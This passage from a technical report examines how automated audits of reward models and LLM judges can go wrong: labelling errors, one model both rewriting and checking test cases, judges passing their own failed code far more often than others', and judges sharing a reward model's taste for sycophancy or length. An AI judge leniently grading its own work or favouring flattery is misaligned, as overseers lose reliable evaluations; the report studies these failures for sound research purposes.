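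The preference judge's verdicts suggest that something like this happened. If a third of the pairs had the feature in both versions, and the judge treated those pairs as ties or split them evenly, they alone would give the rewritten version a win rate of about 0.17. Wang and colleagues report a win rate of only 0.09 for Grok's rewrites (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.13). Either GPT-5-mini found the feature in too many originals, or the judge disliked the rewrite even when the original already had the feature, perhaps because the rewriter added a second, more blatant affirmation or made the response worse in some other way. If a second affirmation also affects the reward, b isn't a fixed amount and the simple correction is too large.

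### Ranking many candidates

A search for unknown biases measures many candidate features and follows up those with the largest estimated effects, which unfairly favours features that are easy to label. The figures below are invented, but the error rates are plausible.

| Feature | Prevalence | Sensitivity / specificity | True gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List formatting | 30% | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
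| Flattery | 5% | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.43 |
| Unwarranted reassurance | 5% | 0.80 / 0.85 | 1.2 | 0.25 |

The weakest bias has the largest estimate and the strongest has the smallest, so an auditor with time to investigate only one would choose lists, the weakest. Counterfactual pairs can produce a similar ranking, because the estimate retains about 99% of the true effect for an exact pattern such as triple spacing but may retain less than half for long bullets.

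A language model is also less likely to propose rare features as possible biases. Wang and colleagues planted biases in a reward model and checked whether a language model would suggest the right feature after reading scored responses. The language model could do so even when heavy random noise obscured the effect on the rewards, but it did much worse when almost none or almost all of the responses had the feature. Labelling errors also shrink the group difference most in these conditions.

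Searching through many candidates also tends to pick out features whose gaps are inflated by labelling errors. Suppose an auditor tests 320 features, none of which affects the reward, and labelling errors shift each observed gap up or down at random with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of the 320 gaps will be about 0.29 on average, however many responses the auditor labels. Retesting that feature on new responses removes chance effects from the first sample but not the labelling error, because the same annotator will make the same mistakes again.

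Chance can also considerably affect a candidate's estimated bias, because each round of Wang and colleagues' search measured candidates on just 16 or 32 requests. Triple spacing raised the reward by 0.41 in its search round and by 1.0 to 1.3 in the final test. A real effect can therefore look much smaller than it is, and the same noise can make a candidate with no effect look promising.

That search doesn't use the group difference, but its results show what this kind of selection might look like with rewriters. GPT-5-mini was the only rewriter during the search, so a candidate was more likely to survive if side effects of GPT-5-mini's edits raised the reward. In the final test, GPT-5-mini's rewrites produced the largest gain for 12 of the 17 features, compared with the five or six expected by chance. Its average gain was 2.03, compared with 1.31 for Claude Haiku and 0.80 for Grok. Selection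 could explain this, but GPT-5-mini may instead make more forceful edits. Either way, an auditor who reported only the gains from the rewriter used in the search would probably have overstated the typical bias.

### How often model labels change a conclusion

No published experiment measures how often labelling errors lead a reward model audit to the wrong result. The closest large test comes from social science. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 37 labelling tasks, including detecting humour, politeness, hate speech and political ideology, from 21 datasets that already had human or otherwise known labels. Eighteen language models relabelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

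The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses a social scientist might have, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression twice, once with the reference labels and once with a model's labels, and compared the conclusions at the usual threshold of p = 0.05.

| Source of labels | False effect | Missed effect | Reversed effect | Average error in size |
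|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 41% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | not reported |

The first column covers hypotheses where the reference labels showed no significant difference, and the next two cover hypotheses where they showed one. The last column covers effects that both sets of labels found in the same direction. Baumann and colleagues gave equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant difference, and put the overall rate of wrong conclusions at 31% for GPT-4o and 50% for the smallest Llama model. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated effect was within 10% of its correct size in only 2.7% of cases.

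The row for random labels shows that labels carrying no information hide almost every real difference but rarely create a false one, as the formula for unrelated errors predicts. GPT-4o's labels created false effects about three times as often as random labels did, so its errors must often have been more common in one of the two groups. This is the social science counterpart of reward-dependent error.

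The 26% overstates how often labelling errors produced an effect where none existed, because some of the hypotheses counted as having no effect probably had a real one that the reference labels narrowly failed to detect. The rate of false effects was close to 70% where the reference p-value was just above 0.05. The researchers also removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed. Those texts were probably the hardest to label, so removing them may have made the risk look smaller than it is.

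On one task, some labels with a weighted F1 score of 93% still led to the wrong conclusion half of the time. The task mattered more than label accuracy, with error rates ranging from 5% for humour to over 65% for political ideology with some models. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones should make fewer mistakes. But the larger models in the table missed far fewer effects than the smallest one and did not produce fewer false effects, so better models may reduce misses faster than false effects.

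The comparison with an audit is also inexact, because the label here was the outcome and the groups were known in advance. An auditor could do the same by comparing how common flattery is among high-scoring and low-scoring responses. If labelling errors are unrelated to reward, the measured difference between the two percentages is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.85 for the flattery annotator at any prevalence. The gap in mean reward shrinks much more, to 0.48 of its true value. Comparing percentages doesn't help with reward-dependent errors, since an annotator that mistakes warmth for flattery will still find too much flattery among the high-scoring responses.

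Baumann and colleagues also measured how often a researcher could reach a wrong conclusion by choosing the model and prompt after seeing the results. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination produced a false one. Where there was a real effect, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. With around 90 or more combinations per task, some would give the wrong answer by chance alone. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered the rates for false and hidden effects to about 70% and 68%. An auditor who tries several annotators and prompts and keeps the one that shows the clearest bias runs the same risk, even without intending to mislead.

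## When one model writes the test cases and checks them

Automated audits often use one language model both to edit responses and to check whether the edits worked. If the model misunderstands a feature, the same misunderstanding affects both steps, so the check won't catch the bad edit.

### Which model does which job

Wang and colleagues search for biases in reward models, as does *RewardExplainer*. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) runs a similar search on language models that act as preference judges. The table shows which model does each job.

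| Job | Wang and colleagues | *RewardExplainer* | Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose features | A language model | A small Qwen3 or Gemma 4 model, first trained on descriptions by GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B |
| Rewrite responses | GPT-5-mini in the search, joined by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast in the final tests | GPT-5.4-mini in training, GPT-5-mini in evaluation, GPT-4o for retraining data | Qwen2.5-72B |
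| Label presence | GPT-5-mini | A language model that quotes evidence, and GPT-4o for retraining data | None |
| Check the rewrites in other ways | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Score the two versions | Skywork-V2-8B for reward, Claude Sonnet 4.5 for preference | Three reward models | The judge under audit, marked against known correct answers |

The overlap between writing and checking in *RewardExplainer* is clearest where its developers retrain a reward model to resist the biases they found. One GPT-4o call inserts a bias into the worse of two responses, and a second call checks that the bias is there. The second call doesn't include the first conversation, but it uses the same model, so it probably applies the description of the bias in the same way.

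Such a check can still reject many pairs. The developers drew 500 response pairs for each of the six biases they found in one reward model, and 775 of the 3,000 pairs survived. However, GPT-4o also had to confirm that the better response was still better and lacked the bias, and a length limit removed some pairs too. We therefore can't tell from this total how often GPT-4o failed to find the bias it had just inserted.

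### How a shared misreading goes unnoticed

Suppose an auditor uses "flattery" to mean undeserved praise, while the model applies the word to any friendly remark. When the auditor tells the model to add flattery to a response, it adds the opening "Thanks for asking, happy to help!", which praises nobody. The auditor then asks the same model whether the response contains flattery, and it answers yes because it applies the same broad definition. The reward model scores the friendly version higher, so the auditor reports a bias towards flattery, although the test measured the effect of friendliness.

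Suppose the model rewrites 200 responses to add flattery. In 190 it adds only a friendly remark, and in 10 it adds real praise. As the annotator, it then labels 198 of them as flattering, including all 10 with praise. The rewrites appear to have succeeded 99% of the time, but only 5% did. If a friendly remark raises the reward by 0.8 and praise has no effect, the average gain is 0.76, and the auditor attributes all of it to flattery. If the reward model instead favoured praise but not friendliness, the same labelling errors would hide most of the bias.

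An accuracy check on ordinary responses could easily miss this. If few of them contain friendly remarks, the annotator's specificity there might be 95%. On the rewrites, it answers "yes" for 188 of the 190 responses without flattery, so its specificity is 1%. The correction for originals that already have the feature assumes that the annotator is equally accurate on originals and rewrites. Here the correction would divide 0.76 by 0.94, making the false estimate slightly larger.

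Real descriptions can also be misread this way. One feature from Wang and colleagues' search is suggesting a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress. In three randomly chosen examples, the users assert that contrails are chemtrails, that a shadow government stole an election, and that Tupac is hiding in Cuba, but none mentions distress. The rewrites add the suggestion anyway and move the condition into the response, as in "If this is causing you distress, consider speaking with a mental health professional." GPT-5-mini found the feature in 99.9% of the rewrites for this description. The rewards in these examples measure the effect of adding a stock sentence, which could differ a great deal from the effect of responding to real distress.

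A description can also be too narrow even when every model reads it correctly. Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B rewarded unsourced quotations, then wrote a broader description themselves, covering any specific made-up detail that isn't obviously wrong. Rewrites with such details gained 2.52 points on average, about twice the gain from the quotations. The researchers caution that a description from the search may cover only a special case of the real bias, or something that tends to accompany it.

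### Named biases without presence labels

Lai and colleagues leave out the presence check. Their search begins with seven known biases, such as a preference for longer answers. A "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites the worse response in each pair to exploit one of them. When the judge under audit wrongly picks that response, the judge has to explain its choice and then elaborate. The teacher reads the longer explanation, names the bias it infers, and merges names that seem to mean the same thing. One of the named biases is "novelty bias", the tendency to overvalue new or unusual information.

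The teacher tests a candidate bias by writing it into the wrong answers of JudgeBench, a set of 620 answer pairs in which the correct answer is known. The bias counts as valid if the judge's error rate rises at all. The test doesn't depend on a model's opinion of which answer is better, which is a strength. But a higher error rate shows only that the rewritten answers were more persuasive, not that they contained the named feature.

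For example, the judge Qwen3-8B had a baseline error rate on the unmodified pairs that varied between 36.6% and 37.1% over four rounds. "Moral licensing" counted as a valid bias with an error rate of 37.1%, which was no higher than this baseline in two of the rounds. "Accuracy bias", "elaboration bias", "explanation bias" and "educational value bias" all produced error rates between 45% and 47%. The teacher may have found four separate weaknesses, or it may have added much the same explanation under four names. Presence labels from an unrelated model could have helped to tell which.

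Length is another possible explanation. On a second benchmark, the teacher's rewrites raised Llama 3.1 8B's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4% and the average length of the wrong answers from 183 to 241 tokens. Cutting the answers to about their original length reduced the error rate to 27.9%. For a Mistral model, the rate rose from 34.7% to 54.7%, then fell to 36.1%. Lai and colleagues conclude that length was not the main cause, because both final rates were still above the starting ones. But shortening the answers removed about 86% of the increase for Llama and 93% for Mistral. It probably also removed some of the biased wording, so the test can't separate the two explanations.

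They also tried two other teachers. Even the weaker one, GPT-OSS-20B, raised error rates by an average of 6.3 points, so the effect doesn't depend on Qwen's writing. But each teacher wrote test cases only for biases it had named itself. A teacher's private misreading would have been most likely to show if another teacher had written test cases from its descriptions.

Human review did catch a different fault. For a harder version of the benchmark, Lai and colleagues collected 1,341 rewritten pairs on which another model, Qwen3-32B, chose the supposedly wrong answer twice. People then discarded 163 of them, or 12%, because the two answers agreed. Without that review, choosing a correct answer in those pairs would have counted as a bias.

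Lai and colleagues argue that their teacher model avoids preference leakage, in which a judge favours models trained on its own output, because it analyses reasoning and doesn't express preferences. Even without preferences, the teacher could still misread the reasoning.

### Whether models go easy on their own text

A model might also understand a feature perfectly and still pass its own work too often. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested for this with yes-or-no questions about single responses, the same format as most presence labels. Twelve models wrote responses and then judged whether their own and each other's met written criteria. For two of the three benchmarks, code determined the correct labels.

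For a judge J and a writer G, the overestimation rate is

O(J, G) = criteria that G failed but J marked as met / all criteria that G failed

O(J, G), the rate at which judge J wrongly passes model G's failed responses, is 1 minus J's specificity on G's responses. The overestimation ratio is O(J, J), the judge's rate on its own responses, divided by its average rate on responses from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 2 means the judge wrongly passes its own failures twice as often as those of unrelated models.

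The table shows four of the twelve judges on IFEval, whose criteria include rules such as "no commas", and on LiveCodeBench, where the criteria are tests that a program must pass. Each pair of percentages gives a judge's overestimation rate, first on its own responses and then on those of unrelated models.

| Judge | IFEval accuracy | IFEval, own / others | IFEval ratio | Code, own / others | Code ratio |
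|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.89 | 98.6% / 95.8% | 1.03 | 13.9% / 9.0% | 1.54 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.89 | 80.0% / 61.7% | 1.30 | 6.3% / 7.6% | 0.83 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.81 | 45.8% / 39.8% | 1.15 | 38.0% / 22.3% | 1.71 |
| GPT-5 | 0.91 | 21.9% / 14.9% | 1.47 | 38.0% / 1.9% | 20.15 |

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but Pombal and colleagues count only two as statistically significant. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, but its own responses failed only 32 criteria, and the 95% confidence interval is 0.48 to 2.53.

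Some ratios are low because the judges passed almost everything. Gemma 3 4B wrongly passed 95.8% of other models' failures, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.04 even if it had passed all of its own. Its accuracy was still 0.89, because most responses met their criteria.

The code results are more worrying. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrongly passed 38% of their own failures, but GPT-5's ratio of 20 is much higher because it was so good at spotting failures in other models' programs. Models that program well may also make subtler mistakes, which are harder to detect. When Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed, the ratio fell to between 5 and 12, which is still large.

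One plausible cause, similar to a shared misreading, is that the mistaken belief behind a faulty program also makes the program look correct to the model that wrote it. Whether a judge recognizes a program as its own may also matter. Among the nine open-weight judges, the ratio on code was 1.88 for programs that a judge identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't.

Using a committee of judges helps in part. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote among five judges from different model families, which reduced the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20 to 4.2. On IFEval, the committee produced no significant reduction for any of its members. The judges also made some of the same mistakes, and voting can't correct an error that most of them share. On criteria that every model's response had failed, they agreed more than chance would predict about which responses to pass.

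More reasoning didn't help either. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned more, its accuracy on IFEval rose from 0.84 to 0.92, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6.

### What carries over to presence labels

An instruction to add flattery is like an IFEval instruction, and a rewrite without flattery is like a response that fails to follow it. If 90% of rewrites really contain the feature and the annotator never misses it, GPT-5's error rates on IFEval would lead the annotator to report a success rate of 92.2% for its own rewrites and 91.5% for an unrelated model's. With GPT-5's much more lopsided error rates on code, the figures would be 93.8% and 90.2%. Even a ratio of 20 between the two error rates would raise the reported success rate by less than four points, whereas the shared misreading in the flattery example raised it from 5% to 99%.

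The objective benchmarks can't measure that larger danger, because code defines each criterion. A judge can misapply a criterion such as "no commas", but it has little room to interpret "comma" differently from the code.

Self-preference could push a bias feature's label in either direction, because the feature isn't a success criterion. HealthBench, the third benchmark Pombal and colleagues used, consists of medical conversations. Some of its criteria describe faults, such as being overly verbose, and the prompt tells the judge to report whether the fault is present, not whether the response is good. This is very close to labelling whether a bias feature is present. On these criteria, a judge that errs in the writer's favour overlooks a fault. A model labelling its own text might therefore miss flattery if it regards flattery as a fault, or report flattery that isn't there if it regards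 it as an instruction it has carried out.

The measured effect was small. When a judge scored its own response instead of another model's, its odds of a favourable error rose by about 8% more on negative criteria than on positive ones. Judges showed no clear additional self-preference on HealthBench's hedging theme. Both results are less certain than the IFEval results because their reference labels came from a majority vote of five language models.

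### Quoted evidence and two judges

In *RewardExplainer*, a language model reads a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring response and marks a feature as present, absent or undecidable in each. It must support these labels by quoting up to five phrases from each response, none longer than five words. The system keeps a feature only if it is clearly present in the higher-scoring response and absent or much weaker in the other. The rewriter then makes its edits at the quoted phrases.

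Quotations make the annotation and rewriting steps more consistent with each other, but not more independent. If the annotator quotes "Thanks for asking" as evidence of flattery, a person reading the quotation would immediately spot the mistake. Without a human reader, the rewriter follows the annotator's misreading, deleting "Thanks for asking" from one response and adding a similar phrase to the other. The reward falls after the deletion and rises after the addition, so friendliness passes the two-way test mislabeled as flattery.

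The labelling isn't blind to the reward, either. The annotator's prompt includes both scores, a statement that the feature may explain the higher one, and instructions to judge each response separately and not to force a contrast. The annotator may still find the feature more readily in the higher-scoring response, which would produce reward-dependent error.

To test the rewrites, the developers had GPT-5-mini edit responses from 50 pairs in three ways: using the description and the quoted evidence, using the description alone, or making random edits without seeing the description. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini then scored the edits from 1 to 10. A high score required adding or removing the feature without changing anything else.

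| Type of edit | Adding the feature: GPT-5-mini / GPT-4.1-mini | Removing the feature: GPT-5-mini / GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| With quoted evidence | 9.60 / 9.49 | 9.32 / 9.19 |
| From the description alone | 9.38 / 9.44 | 7.97 / 8.43 |
| Random | 3.17 / 3.33 | 1.82 / 4.21 |

GPT-5-mini doesn't seem to have inflated the scores of its own edits in general, since it gave the lower score in four of the six comparisons. Both judges gave higher scores to the edits guided by evidence, but for removal the advantage was larger with GPT-5-mini as the judge (1.35 points) than with GPT-4.1-mini (0.76 points).

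The two judges disagreed most on random edits that were supposed to remove a feature, which scored 1.82 with one judge and 4.21 with the other. The right answer is easiest to predict for these edits, because an editor that doesn't know the feature should rarely remove it. GPT-4.1-mini may have wrongly concluded that the feature was gone, or it may have given credit for leaving the rest of the response intact. We can't tell which, because a single score covers both. The judges' close agreement on good edits is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI developed both models and they could easily make the same mistakes.

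Edits can also have side effects even when average scores are high. One feature in this test was inviting the user to say which type of wave they meant. To add it, GPT-5-mini replaced an irrelevant question about waves on the moon with a clarifying question, and the reward rose by 2.47. Deleting a similar invitation from the better response lowered the reward by only 0.31. Some of the 2.47 increase probably came from removing the irrelevant question, but *RewardExplainer* counts any change in the expected direction as a success.

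### Several rewriters and a blind test

Using several rewriters can expose a misreading that only one of them makes. If, when asked to add flattery, GPT-5-mini adds friendliness while Claude Haiku and Grok add praise, and the reward model rewards only friendliness, then only GPT-5-mini's rewrites will gain reward. Wang and colleagues require evidence from two of the three rewriters, so they would reject the supposed flattery bias. Something like this may have happened with cognitive psychology vocabulary, where GPT-5-mini's rewrites gained far more reward than the others', though GPT-5-mini may simply have added more of it.

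The requirement does not help when two rewriters share the misreading. Wang and colleagues found that the three rewriters' gains on individual responses were positively correlated, which suggests that the models made similar edits. They would make similar edits whether they all understood the description correctly or all misread it in the same way.

Wang and colleagues give a single success rate for each feature, but separate rates for each rewriter would have been more informative. If GPT-5-mini had found a feature in nearly all of its own rewrites but in far fewer of Claude's, that could mean the two models understood the feature's description differently.

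Wang and colleagues also ran a blind test. They gave a language model the original responses and their rewrites, but not the description of the feature the rewriter had added, and asked it to name that feature. Another model rated how closely the answer matched the description, from 1 to 5. In the vast majority of cases, the answer and the description were essentially the same.

This test can catch some misreadings that all the rewriters share. If a model is given "Thanks for asking, happy to help!" without the word "flattery" in its prompt, it may well answer "adds a friendly opening", and the mismatch with "flattery" should lower the rating. That could happen even if the same model wrote the edit, because it now has to describe the text instead of applying a label.

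But the final step compares two descriptions, so the rater doesn't need to look at the responses. If the naming model also labels friendly remarks as flattery, it will output "adds flattery" and get a perfect rating. The mental health feature would probably pass for a similar reason. The rewriter's added sentence repeats most of the description, so a model naming the change would likely repeat it too, even though the condition had moved from the user's situation into the response.

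The test can also miss unintended changes. For a feature about mistakes that lead to discovery, one rewrite took the five-word refusal "I can't fulfill that request" and added 24 words on how people get caught sneaking into concerts. A model could name that feature correctly without mentioning that the response was almost six times as long, or that a plain refusal had become a partial answer.

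## When the annotator shares the reward model's biases or lineage

Even when an auditor uses one model to write the test cases and another to check them, both may share a lineage with the reward model under audit. Developers draw on a small number of language models for the weights, text and preference labels that go into new ones. An annotator with the same biases as the reward model may mislabel the responses that the reward model overrates. A preference judge with those biases may favor the same responses, and the audit then won't count the overrating as a bias.

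### How the models become related

Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model that Wang and colleagues audited, has many such connections. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe how they started with the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, and trained it to produce scores instead of text. An annotator built on the same weights would begin with the same internal representation of language. One built on a larger Llama model would probably have learned from much of the same text.

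Training data also connects the reward model to other language models. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, and language models had written the request, the responses or both in over 99% of the pairs. The reward model therefore learned what good and bad answers look like mainly from text written by other models.

Language models also labelled which response was better in many pairs. A team of fewer than 20 people first checked a small set by hand. Language models then labelled more pairs, each time given up to eight similar pairs that people had labelled. Liu and colleagues trained an early reward model on the language models' labels, tested it on the human ones, and looked for new pairs similar to those it got wrong. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs, of which people had fully checked fewer than 500,000. The remaining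 tens of millions of pairs were filtered automatically, with no new human labels. Language models chose the label when the early reward model's preference differed from the original one, and a second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, filtered the pairs further. The final training set had 26 million pairs.

Every model that Wang and colleagues used for rewriting, labelling or judging has a relative among those labellers.

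| Model in the audit | Job in the audit | Relatives that labelled Skywork's training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Rewriter and annotator | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rewriter | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Rewriter | Grok 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Preference judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 |

Human judgement shaped the data. Liu and colleagues had language models relabel pairs that people had already checked. Without help, the models matched the human labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. When given human guidance and similar human-labelled examples, they matched 93% and 84%. People who reviewed a sample from the automatic stage agreed with 86% of the labels it had kept and 92% of those it had reversed. The human labels weren't fully independent of language models, because the annotators could consult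 GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models before making the final decision.

Flattery and hedging probably matter most in subjective pairs, where 16% of the guided labels still differed from the human ones. Random errors do little harm, but errors that tend to favour flattery could be enough to train a reward model to favour it too. One reward model developed a strong preference for lists when false comparisons favouring lists made up only 1.4% of its training pairs.

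Liu and colleagues also combined the judgments of several language models so that no single model's bias would dominate. This should remove biases specific to Claude or GPT, but it keeps any biases the labelling models share, and an auditor's preference judge is likely to have those too.

### What a reward model keeps from its base model

Reward models keep some traits of the pretrained models they are built on, even after preference training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models, some built on Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then looked up the scores of words that psychologists associate with agency, meaning the pursuit of one's own goals ("success",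 "freedom"), or with communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "family").

The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked communion words lower. The ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models. The pattern reversed for a question about the worst thing ever, as it should if the scores reflect values and not just familiarity with certain words.

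The same difference exists in the language models from which these reward models came. To find the words that most distinguish Llama from Gemma, Christian and colleagues scored each word as

½(p + q)(log q − log p)

where p is the probability that Gemma gives the word as an answer and q is the probability that Llama gives it. The first factor stops words that neither model would use from dominating the result. In a comparison of two small models, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a Markdown symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

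Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With more than about 100,000 pairs, it mostly disappeared. However, reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, still differed from both others after 100,000 pairs, and two reward models from another team showed a large gap after more than 630,000. That team's training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and may also have preserved the base model's values.

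Skywork-V2-8B's developers trained it on 26 million preference pairs, roughly 250 times the largest set in these experiments, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry method, so its inherited bias towards agency is probably small. An auditor should worry more about reward models trained on little preference data, especially when the annotator comes from the same base model. Even then, the experiments show only that reward models inherit preferences for certain values from their base models. They don't test whether a Llama-based annotator would mislabel hedging or flattery in responses that a Llama-based reward model scores highly.

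### When the annotator misses what the reward model likes

Suppose both models learned from chatbot transcripts in which good answers often open with "Great question!" The reward model scores responses with this opening higher. The annotator treats the phrase as ordinary politeness and answers "no" when asked whether these responses contain flattery. It answers "yes" only to gushing praise, which the reward model scores lower. This reward-dependent error puts many of the highest-reward flattering responses in the "no" group, so the estimated bias is too small. A shared tendency can also make the estimate too large, for example if the reward model gives warm responses higher scores and the annotator mistakes their warmth for flattery.

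Shared lineage makes reward-dependent labeling errors more likely, but they can happen without it whenever some property of the text, such as its length, affects both the label and the reward. An annotator closely related to the reward model causes no such errors if it labels the feature correctly.

Wang and colleagues' main results avoid this failure because they use the paired difference, which doesn't depend on presence labels. The group difference does depend on them, so an audit based on it is vulnerable. Both kinds of audit can be misled by a preference judge that shares the reward model's biases.

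### When the judge approves of the bias

Wang and colleagues count a feature that raises the reward as a bias only if the judge's win rate, J(A), is below 0.5. This condition separates faults from improvements, which a good reward model should reward. It also means that the audit can't find a fault if the judge's win rate for it is 0.5 or higher.

In the extreme case, the reward model serves as its own judge, and J(A) is the share of pairs in which adding the feature raises the reward. The feature would then count as a bias only if adding it lowered the reward in most pairs but raised it enough in the rest to make the average change positive. Otherwise, the audit would find no biases, however many the reward model had.

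A partial overlap has a milder effect. Let m be the share of pairs in which the reward model favours the version with the feature, and let h be the share in which people do. Suppose the judge follows the reward model's taste in a fraction s of pairs and human taste in the others. Its win rate is

J = s × m + (1 − s) × h

and it clears the feature once s reaches (0.5 − h)/(m − h). If people choose a feature in 2% of pairs and the reward model favours it in 90%, the judge would have to follow the reward model in 55% of pairs before it cleared the feature. If people choose a mild form of flattery in 45% of pairs and the reward model favours it in 80%, an overlap of 14% is enough. A related judge will still reject triple spacing. It is much more likely to clear faults that people dislike only slightly.

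These errors are hard to correct later. During the search, candidates with high win rates tend to drop out, so the language model has fewer chances to write variations of them. Manual review comes after the judge filters the candidates and can only remove more of them. It can catch a harmless feature that the judge wrongly flagged, but the reviewer never sees a real bias that the judge approved. Readers can check the examples that Wang and colleagues print, but these can only support the biases that the search found, not reveal the ones it missed.

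When a reward model and a language-model judge disagree, the judge may be the one that is wrong. On a private set of human preferences, Liu and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o and 72.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, the reward model had an advantage because it was trained on labels from the same team, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a newer judge than the two tested.

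### Which features a related judge would clear

The table applies Wang and colleagues' definition to real figures, using the human votes that Bharadwaj and colleagues collected. For each of the five features in that study, it shows how often people and reward models chose the version with more of the feature. The last two columns give the definition's result, first with people as the judge and then with a judge whose preferences exactly match the reward models'. A feature counts as rewarded here if the reward models favoured it in more than half of the pairs, although R(A) is an average gain and could occasionally give a different result.

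| Feature | People | Reward models | Verdict with people as judge | Verdict with a judge like the reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | Bias | Wrongly cleared |
| Vagueness | Below 50% | About 61% | Bias | Wrongly cleared |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | Not rewarded overall | Not rewarded overall |
| List structure | About 90% | 89.5% | Cleared | Cleared |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | Slightly less than people | Not rewarded overall | Not rewarded overall |

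A judge that shared the reward models' preferences would therefore wrongly clear length and vagueness. For length, an overlap of 62% would be enough, by the formula above. Neither test flags jargon, but for a different reason. The reward models favoured it more than twice as often as people did, but still in slightly less than half of the pairs, so the definition doesn't count it as a bias regardless of the judge.

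Real language-model judges have preferences that differ from people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose between the two versions. The models' choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness, and the models favoured vague answers more often than people did.

The clearest danger in using such a model to judge an audit is that it prefers sycophantic responses about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for people. The four reward models in this test didn't favour sycophancy overall, but others may, and in the test by Fein and colleagues reward models often preferred responses that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion. If evaluators also favour flattery by 25 to 35 points more than people do elsewhere, they would choose a flattering feature in at least half of the pairs whenever people choose it more than about 15% to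 25% of the time. An audit that used them would not flag any of these features as a bias, including many that most people dislike.

The human figure is less reliable than it looks. Reported agreement among people on sycophancy was 74.1%, on a measure that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. All three people therefore agreed on only about 22% of the pairs that had a clear majority, compared with the 25% expected if they had voted at random. The rewriting prompt had asked for more agreement with the user without going "over the top", so people may not have minded the result. The evaluators, however, clearly preferred the flattering responses.

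These figures measure only preference, because the evaluators were not asked whether a response contained flattery. A model that chooses the flattering version 80% of the time might still label flattery perfectly. The result is a reason to distrust such a model as a preference judge, but it is little evidence of how reliable the model is as an annotator.

### How much relatedness changes a judge's verdict

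Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured the effect of lineage on judges directly. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 requests. They then trained copies of two smaller "student" models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, with each copy learning from one larger model's answers. They used versions of the students without earlier training as assistants, so that no student had already learned from another chatbot's answers. The three larger models then judged the students' answers against each other.

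If judges are fair, a student's win rate shouldn't depend on whether its own teacher is the judge. The preference leakage score measures how far it does. For students i and j, let WR(i, i) be student i's win rate when its teacher judges, and WR(i, j) its win rate when the other student's teacher judges. The advantage for student i is

[WR(i, i) − average] / average

where the average is the mean of the two win rates. The score is the mean of the advantages of the two students. It is 0 for fair judges. If the students are evenly matched and the judges equally biased, a score of 20% means that each student wins 60% of contests before its own teacher and 40% before the other.

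Li and colleagues compared three ways the judge can be related to the model that wrote the training data: they can be the same model, one can have learned from the other, or both can belong to one family. The results are for Mistral students, with GPT and Gemini as the competing sources. The last column converts each score into win rates for evenly matched students.

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Preference leakage score | Win rate before a related / the other judge |
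|---|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% | 62% / 38% |
| Writer learned from the judge, same requests reused | 19.3% | 60% / 40% |
| Writer learned from the judge, new requests | 22.3% | 61% / 39% |
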